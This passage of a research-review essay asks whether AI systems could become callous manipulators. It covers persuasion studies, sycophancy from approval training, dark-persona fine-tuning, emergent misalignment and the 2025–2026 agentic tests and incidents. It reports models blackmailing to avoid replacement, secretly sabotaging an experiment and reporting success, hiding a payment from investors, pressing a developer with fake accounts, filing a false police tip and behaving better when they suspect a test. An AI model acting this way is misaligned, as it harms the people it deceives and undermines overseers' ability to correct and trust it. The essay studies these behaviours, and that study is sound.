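Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found a clearer benefit. In studies with 1,788 people, messages that ChatGPT tailored to a psychological profile were more influential than non-personalised ones. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the teams defined and carried out personalisation differently. The format may also matter. In a conversation, people say what bothers them and any competent model can respond without a profile, but a single message has to work without that feedback.

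These results weaken the idea that an AI would succeed by finding each person's weak spot. But most of them concern opinions on public policy, not emotional needs such as the widow's loneliness. No ethics board would approve an experiment in which an AI befriended a grieving woman for weeks to get her savings, so the evidence doesn't show whether that would work better than sending her many facts about late fees.

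It is also unclear whether persuading people with a large number of facts counts as manipulation. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Either would be fairly close to honest persuasion. But people may also assume that a case with many points is strong without examining any of them, and an AI that relied on this would be exploiting a weakness in their reasoning. Hackenburg and Wagner's team say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

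The AI systems often got facts wrong. In the 2025 experiments, 62 percent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to focus on information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the 2026 experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. How much people suspected the AI of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false.

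When the 2025 team told a model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The errors models made without that instruction were probably a by-product of the demand for so many facts. Lying would make little difference to how well a system trained only to persuade did its job, at least until someone checked its claims.

### Whether manipulative tactics work

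The DeepMind experiments tested manipulative tactics more directly. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to consider a public policy or to choose between two investment funds or two health supplements. Some people talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to promote one side. In one version the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The table shows how many people who started on the opposite side switched to the promoted one.

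| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The team counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. About 30 percent of the AI's messages contained one when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 9 percent when it had only the goal. The extra tactics made no significant difference to people's views on policy. On health, the AI instructed to manipulate did change more minds, so the tactics may sometimes help.

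People changed their opinions less when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked other groups or tried to make them distrust institutions or the people around them. These are only correlations, and the AI might have appealed to fear mostly when people were already resisting.

A set of cards is a weak comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that Gemini manipulates better than a person would. The 9 percent is more relevant to whether an AI would manipulate people when that served its goals, because the model used those tactics without being told to and despite instructions not to deceive. In simulated conversations, with another model playing the participant, 22 percent of its messages contained a manipulative tactic when it had a hidden goal, compared with 2 percent when its job was to help the participant decide. If the counts are roughly right, giving a model a side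 to promote is enough to make it more manipulative.

### How far the results extend

The effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 percent of the change in opinion remained after a month. When Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The team detected no effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children.

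If a belief fades soon after someone is persuaded of it, that is a bigger problem for a political campaign than for a fraudster. The fraudulent debt collector needs the widow to believe the lie only until her payment goes through.

Most of the results also concern stated opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. Akbulut and colleagues did ask people for money, with mixed results. In the investment task, 62 percent of people who had talked to the manipulative AI staked a bonus on their choice, compared with 52 percent of those who had read the cards. Talking to the AI did not significantly increase donations to a political cause or spending on supplements. All of these sums were small, and no controlled experiment has shown that an AI can persuade people to give up their savings.

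Paid participants may be easier to persuade than the public. In the contest with the debaters, researchers paid people about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A voter who gets an unexpected message about immigration can delete it. The AI also competed only with people the participants didn't know, and it might do worse against a sister or a family doctor.

But a real manipulator could do things that no researcher would allow, such as threatening people, pretending to be their bank or talking to them for months. The experiments may therefore underestimate what AI can do to a vulnerable person, even if they overestimate its effect on an ordinary voter.

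### Rewarding approval

In all of these experiments, people told the AI which side to take. A model can also learn to manipulate without such instruction if its training rewards pleasing people. An example with invented numbers shows how training can produce sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear.

1. Users show a chatbot their business plans. It gushes over one plan in ten and gives honest criticism of the rest.
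2. Users give a thumbs-up to 80 percent of the gushing replies and 60 percent of the honest ones.
3. The company trains the chatbot to imitate the replies that got a thumbs-up. For every 100 plans, that means 8 gushing replies and 54 honest ones, so gushing makes up 13 percent of the examples.
4. The new version gushes 13 percent of the time, and the company repeats the process.

Each round multiplies the ratio of gushing to honest replies by 80/60. The chatbot gushes slightly more than half the time after eight rounds and 92 percent of the time after sixteen. Nobody at the company asked for flattery, and the chatbot doesn't need to want to please anyone or think poorly of its users.

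In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown in simulations that training on user feedback could produce behavior much worse than flattery. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from language models playing users. These users disliked hearing that a travel booking had failed, so the model learned to say that it had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

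The model also learned which users to manipulate. In one version of the therapy test, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model identified these users and gave them that encouragement, while giving the other 98 percent sensible advice.

A model can flatter a small group of vulnerable users while staying candid with the majority. Suppose that most users approve of 60 percent of candid replies and 40 percent of flattering ones, while the vulnerable 2 percent approve of 30 percent of candid replies and 90 percent of flattering ones. A model that is candid with everybody gets 59.4 percent approval, one that flatters everybody gets 41 percent, and one that flatters only the vulnerable users gets 60.6 percent. The gain from selective flattery is tiny, but training can still reinforce this behavior, and a supervisor who reads only a sample of the conversations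 may not notice the flattery.

Targeting people's weaknesses in this way seemed to matter little in political debates. The two results are compatible because tailoring a message helps only when people respond differently to the same words. Facts about a policy seem to affect most people in much the same way, whereas a message encouraging someone to go back to heroin pleases very few. In the simulation, vulnerable users were easy to recognise because the researchers had written hints of gullibility or dependence into their descriptions. Vulnerable users may be harder to recognise in real life, although many people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves.

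Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing in safety training and by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. Both methods helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler kinds of manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

When the researchers let the models write out private reasoning before replying, some of it looked like strategic manipulation. More often, the models gave reasons why the harmful advice was good for the user, which fits poorly with the comparison to a psychopath who knows exactly what he is doing.

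### Competing for an audience

Companies also compete for customers, and a model can learn from what wins them over. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and twenty simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the version that most readers preferred, and in some cases also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

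Another model checked the results for harmful content, such as false product claims, invented news and encouragement of dangerous behaviour. Such content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were told to be truthful. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Most of the other increases were smaller, such as the rise in false claims in Qwen's sales pitches from 0.9 to 1.4 percent.

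El and Zou describe this as a bargain in which a model becomes more successful but less honest. Their results don't always fit that description, and dishonesty was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for success. With one training method, Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but won almost no extra customers. Llama's social media posts became more popular while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent.

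The readers were also simulated, and their preferences might have differed from real people's. El and Zou checked one case with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. So training on simulated customers can make sales pitches more appealing to real people.

In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used feedback from real people to train a model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least a dozen replies and sent the one the model rated most persuasive. With open models, this made the chatbot 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers hadn't rewarded inaccuracy, but the system that picked the replies didn't penalize it.

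The same team also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This raised the share of accurate claims by almost 5 percentage points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive. A company that measured only persuasion would have no reason to choose that method.

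## Dark personas and harmful conduct in language models

Training a model to win customers or votes can make it slightly less honest about products and candidates. Other kinds of training have changed models' behavior much more broadly, sometimes with only a few dozen examples. Language models are the closest thing we have to a copy of human social intelligence, so some of the most direct evidence about the psychopath scenario comes from how easily they take on a callous character and how they behave when nobody has asked for one.

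### Dark traits in 318 people

Roshni Lulla, who told Crable how easily chatbots turn sociopathic, has studied the question with people as well as machines. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, first measured psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism in 318 people. They then tried to produce the same traits in language models. (A "model organism" is a system that researchers make misbehave on purpose so that they can study it, much as biologists breed mice with a disease.)

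The participants answered 27 questions about dark traits and 36 about empathy, which covered recognising what others feel, sharing it, and enjoying other people's pain. Most participants also responded to 20 moral dilemmas. In half of these, a harmful act served a greater good, such as killing one person to save several, while in the rest the benefit was too small to justify the harm. In another task, people could earn more by sending another player a false message that cost that player money. Other tasks were games of risk and stealth.

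Psychopathy was the easiest trait to predict. Answers about empathy, together with age and gender, accounted for about 54 percent of the variation in psychopathy scores, and enjoying others' pain was the strongest predictor. The dilemmas, the games and the chances to lie added nothing to the prediction. The result may partly reflect overlap between the questionnaires, since a person who admits to being cold on one will probably admit it on another.

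Machiavellian people were more willing to accept harm for a greater good. Narcissists lied more for money, but this link is unreliable, because the formula for narcissism predicted new people's scores less accurately than guessing the average for everyone. Lulla and colleagues regard pleasure in others' pain as the main link between the three traits. But in their own analysis of how the measures relate, failure to share other people's feelings was more central, which would make indifference the core of a dark personality rather than sadism.

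### Thirty-six answers to a questionnaire

Lulla and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models, giving the finished models extra training on a small set of examples. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The examples came from published personality questionnaires, with 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the psychopathy statements for its models. Each example paired a question about how the model would respond to a statement, such as "It is wise to flatter important people", with the darkest answer.

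The team tested the models on questions that were not in the training examples. Trait and empathy scores run from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Unmodified models | Trained on Machiavellianism | Trained on narcissism | Trained on psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
| Narcissism | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 |
| Psychopathy | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
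| Not enjoying others' pain | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Accepts harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% |
| Accepts harm without a good reason | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Honesty that helps another player, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 |

Unmodified models scored lower on psychopathy than on narcissism or Machiavellianism. After training, they changed in ways the examples had not covered. Most strikingly, the models trained on narcissism statements told the most selfish lies, even though many of those statements are about vanity, such as liking to look at oneself in the mirror. The Machiavellian result is less surprising, because those examples had taught the models to agree that they would cheat if they were unlikely to get caught.

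Training on Machiavellianism made the models more psychopathic than training on psychopathy did, and every version scored highest on Machiavellianism. The models seem to have learned something closer to a general villain persona than to any single trait.

A major limitation is that Lulla and colleagues also gave the models a standing instruction that described them as trained "to simulate personality profiles for psychological study" and told them to emulate the traits. A model that then lied for points may only have been following that instruction. The tests also called for a number or a yes or no, and the training left the models bad at much else. The high score for cognitive empathy therefore reflects how well a model rated itself at reading people and doesn't show that it could read anyone. The study is good evidence that models encode what dark personalities are like and can quickly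 adopt one, but poor evidence about what they do by themselves.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Fine-tuning can make a model malicious even when the training data, unlike questionnaire answers, isn't about character. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes without warning them. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley's team used the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to bad behaviour in general. Training on wrong answers to trivia can have the same effect. Lulla told Crable about a model that had learned that the capital of Germany was Paris, and then said racist things and talked about killing humans.

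When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the models learned to write the same code without turning malicious.

Harmful conduct can emerge even when nobody chooses bad examples for training. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 in which a model trained on real coding tasks learned to cheat at them. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to do so.

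Researchers have looked inside models for whatever changes when this happens. Chen and colleagues (2025) found persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. As an illustration, shrink the model's activity to two numbers, and say that they average (4, 1) when it plays a cruel character and (1, 2) when it plays a kind one. The difference, (3, −1), is the vector for cruelty. To score a new reply, multiply its numbers by those of the vector and add the results:

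- kind character: 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1
- cruel character: 4 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 11
- new reply with activity (3, 1): 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8

The new reply is seven-tenths of the way from kind to cruel. A real model has thousands of such numbers, but the calculation is the same. Researchers can also use the vector to steer a model, as they did with Claude's emotion patterns. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can activate internal features of a "bad persona". This would explain why training on bad code affects answers on unrelated subjects.

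### A hidden psychopath or many characters

Some people take these results to mean that every model has a psychopath inside it, and that safety training has only taught it to behave politely. Lulla and colleagues sometimes come close to this view. They speculate that safety training suppresses psychopathy in particular without removing it, because unmodified models scored lowest on that trait and their scores on it rose the most after modification.

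The numbers don't support that inference very well, because a trait that starts lower has more room to rise. Training on psychopathy raised the psychopathy score from 2.16 to 3.58, half the distance to the maximum of 5. It also raised the Machiavellianism score from 2.73 to 3.96, or 54 percent of the distance. By this measure, psychopathy didn't rebound more readily than Machiavellianism.

The other reading is that a model trained on human writing can play many human characters, including nurses and fraudsters, and that later training selects among them. Anthropic published a version of this view in February 2026 as *The Persona Selection Model*. This view also fits Byrnes's claim that today's models behave well mainly because they imitate people.

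Some invented numbers show how a few examples could change the selection. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a model gives 99 percent of the weight to a decent professional and 1 percent to a malicious one. The decent professional hands over insecure code without a warning 1 percent of the time, and the malicious one does so half the time. Each example of such code then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the malicious character has about 34 percent of the weight after one example and 96 percent after two. The model also takes on that character's other habits, although no example contained them. But if a teacher has asked for the insecure code, both characters would write it, so the odds don't change and the model remains decent. Real training adjusts weights gradually and doesn't literally follow this calculation, but the pattern matches what Betley's team found.

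The two readings imply different results from training models toward decency. If decency is only a mask, good examples should do little more than strengthen the mask. When Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the opposite answers to the same questionnaires, the overall dark score fell to 1.89, below that of the unmodified models. Lulla had told Crable that kindly prompts only left chatbots neutral, so fine-tuning may work where prompting doesn't. A critic could still argue that the training changed only how the models answer questionnaires. Better evidence comes from how models behave in situations unlike their training.

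### The blackmail experiments of 2025

The scenario in which Claude blackmails an executive over an affair comes from tests Anthropic ran in 2025. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or other misconduct in up to 96 percent of trials in some versions, according to The Jerusalem Post. It did so most readily when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Models from other companies behaved similarly, often against explicit instructions. Models behaved worse when they judged the situation to be real.

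Anthropic made the story vivid on purpose. A member of its alignment team said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). The 96 percent blackmail rate was measured in a story written to tempt the model, so it is very weak evidence of how often an AI office assistant would blackmail its boss.

The reasoning that models wrote beforehand is more informative. One model's goal was to serve American interests. It noted that it couldn't do so once it was decommissioned, called blackmail an "ethical gray area" and went ahead because the stakes were high. This supports the claim that an AI would manipulate people when that served its goals. The reasoning shows no sign that the model wanted to hurt the executive.

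Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the behavior also had a less calculated cause. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training was on ordinary chats, so the model had little guidance on how to behave when acting on its own. They suggest that it took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction about AI usually does. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if training had tied good conduct to the Claude character without changing the others.

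### Training on reasons

Anthropic first tried training the model on thousands of similar temptations, each paired with a response that declined it. Kutasov and colleagues compared this with other training on Claude Sonnet 4, using three scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of declining similar temptations | 15% |
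| Similar examples in which the model also explains its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Advising users about their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

In the examples in the last row, a user could get something reasonable by breaking a rule, and the model gave careful advice. The model never faced that choice or took any action itself, yet training on these examples taught it to avoid misconduct as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the test. It also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misconduct was 19 percent when the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why).

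Training on documents about the constitution, together with fiction in which AIs behave admirably, also reduced the rate of blackmail, from 65 to 19 percent. None of the stories was about blackmail, but many described how an AI kept calm, set limits and dealt with criticism in difficult conversations. A model can apparently learn a decent character from stories about other situations, much as it can learn a villainous one from bad code.

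Training directly on cases like the test lowered the score on the test without improving the model on separate audits, so it mostly removed the evidence of a problem. Anthropic released only two models trained this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

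### Sabotage and fraud in newer models

Blackmail has almost disappeared from the original test. According to an Anthropic announcement quoted in skybrian's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model has resorted to it since Haiku 4.5. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for other harmful behavior in simulations with 14 models from six companies.

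In one scenario, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment that would train away a model's ability to report on itself, and with it any way for the model to withdraw consent. The project leader overrules the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. In one run it made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked precise questions. Kimi K2.6 hid something once. The ten other models hid nothing in 200 runs, but many of them blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of its 20 runs.

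A psychopath is an odd comparison for an assistant that deceives its employer to protect another model's welfare. People could no longer trust the laboratory's results, but the assistant deceives them because it cares about something and overrules people for its sake. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports a similar case, in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. It also helped an employee blow the whistle.

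GPT-5.5 was too obliging in one run of a scenario and too independent in others. In the scenario, it works on the laptop of Marcus, who is closing down his company and has paid himself $35,000 that the investors don't know about. In one run, it sent 11 investors a notice with a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved. When an investor asked about a gap, it drafted a friendly reply that left out the payment, and it later removed the payment from the records. It refused only when Marcus asked it to rewrite board minutes. In other runs, it declined to send the notice or warned the investors without telling Marcus.

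The obliging version more closely resembles the debt collector, which also does harm on its owner's behalf. But a fixed psychopathic character would not produce all three responses to the same situation. The model's conduct seems to depend on small differences in what it notices and how it understands its role.

Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some, working mostly with a few of the models. Their rates therefore show that a behaviour recurs, but can't be used to rank models or estimate how often the behaviour occurs in offices.

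### Harm to real people

Some victims have been real people. Lynch and colleagues describe an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer to make him change his mind after he turned down its contribution to a software project.

A more serious case became public in August 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its usual safeguards against hacking turned off and internet access left on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one of these runs, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

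The model manipulated a stranger as a means to an end, though nobody had told it to. This is probably the closest a real system has come to the psychopath scenario. In a review of similar incidents, Anthropic found two recurring faults: Claude tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The second fault is close to callousness. The first makes callousness less clear, because a model that has convinced itself that the developer is part of an exercise isn't knowingly hurting anyone, even if the belief is convenient.

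The false police tip is harder to classify. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 visit randomly selected webpages, make up an example task for each and carry it out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description.

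The website marked the tip as spam, and no detective ever saw it. The police learned of the tip only in October, when Anthropic told them, and they called the delay unacceptable. They reminded technology companies that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The model most likely invented the sighting of the murderer because it was imitating a person filling in that form, and witnesses usually report having seen something. Imitating people is supposed to be the safe way for a model to learn, but here it seems to have led to a false report. A man who made up such a sighting would be malicious, attention-seeking or very disturbed, and none of these fits the model. It gained nothing if the police believed it, since any text in the box would have completed the task. There isn't even enough evidence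 that it was aware of the victim's family to call it indifferent to them.

Anthropic attributes most of the unintended actions it disclosed in October to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. This explanation fits some of the other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), such as getting at data behind a fee. It fits the tip that gave police false evidence about a murder less well, because nothing stood in the model's way. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms. A person with ordinary social instincts would not have needed a rule against sending such a tip. Although the deception served no goal, the case supports the restraint premise in one respect, because something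 that holds people back was missing or failed to operate.

### How far the good results can be trusted

Haiku 4.5, which sent the tip, belongs to the generation of models that stopped blackmailing people in tests. Anthropic put little trust in that improvement. In the document it released with the model in October 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025), it withheld the full results because the model so often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic assumed that the model also recognised tests when it didn't say so.

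A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly lower its measured rate of misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it believes are real and never in those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 90 percent of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 1 percent. A newer model that behaves no better but suspects 98 percent of tests will score 0.2 percent and appear to have improved fivefold.

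Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the cyber tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether better training or better recognition of tests explains the improvement. But recognising a test doesn't always lead to good behaviour. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scenario might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8.

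Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low, though it acknowledges that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that conclusion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to the models' good character, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on what Anthropic had written.

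Models' limited ability is a poor long-term reason for reassurance, because companies are working hard to remove those limits. It is also less reassuring about manipulation than about catastrophe, because a model that couldn't possibly take over a power grid could still easily frighten a widow into paying.

That leaves good character, on which Anthropic's own researchers differ. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to learn why it acted.

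Kutasov and colleagues don't really contradict him. They too found that the most direct kind of training failed to carry over, and their successes came from particular methods on smaller and older models. The improvement survived reinforcement learning and even grew, but that reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness. They did not test whether a model trained on stories about admirable AIs would stay admirable if a lender then rewarded it for recovering money.
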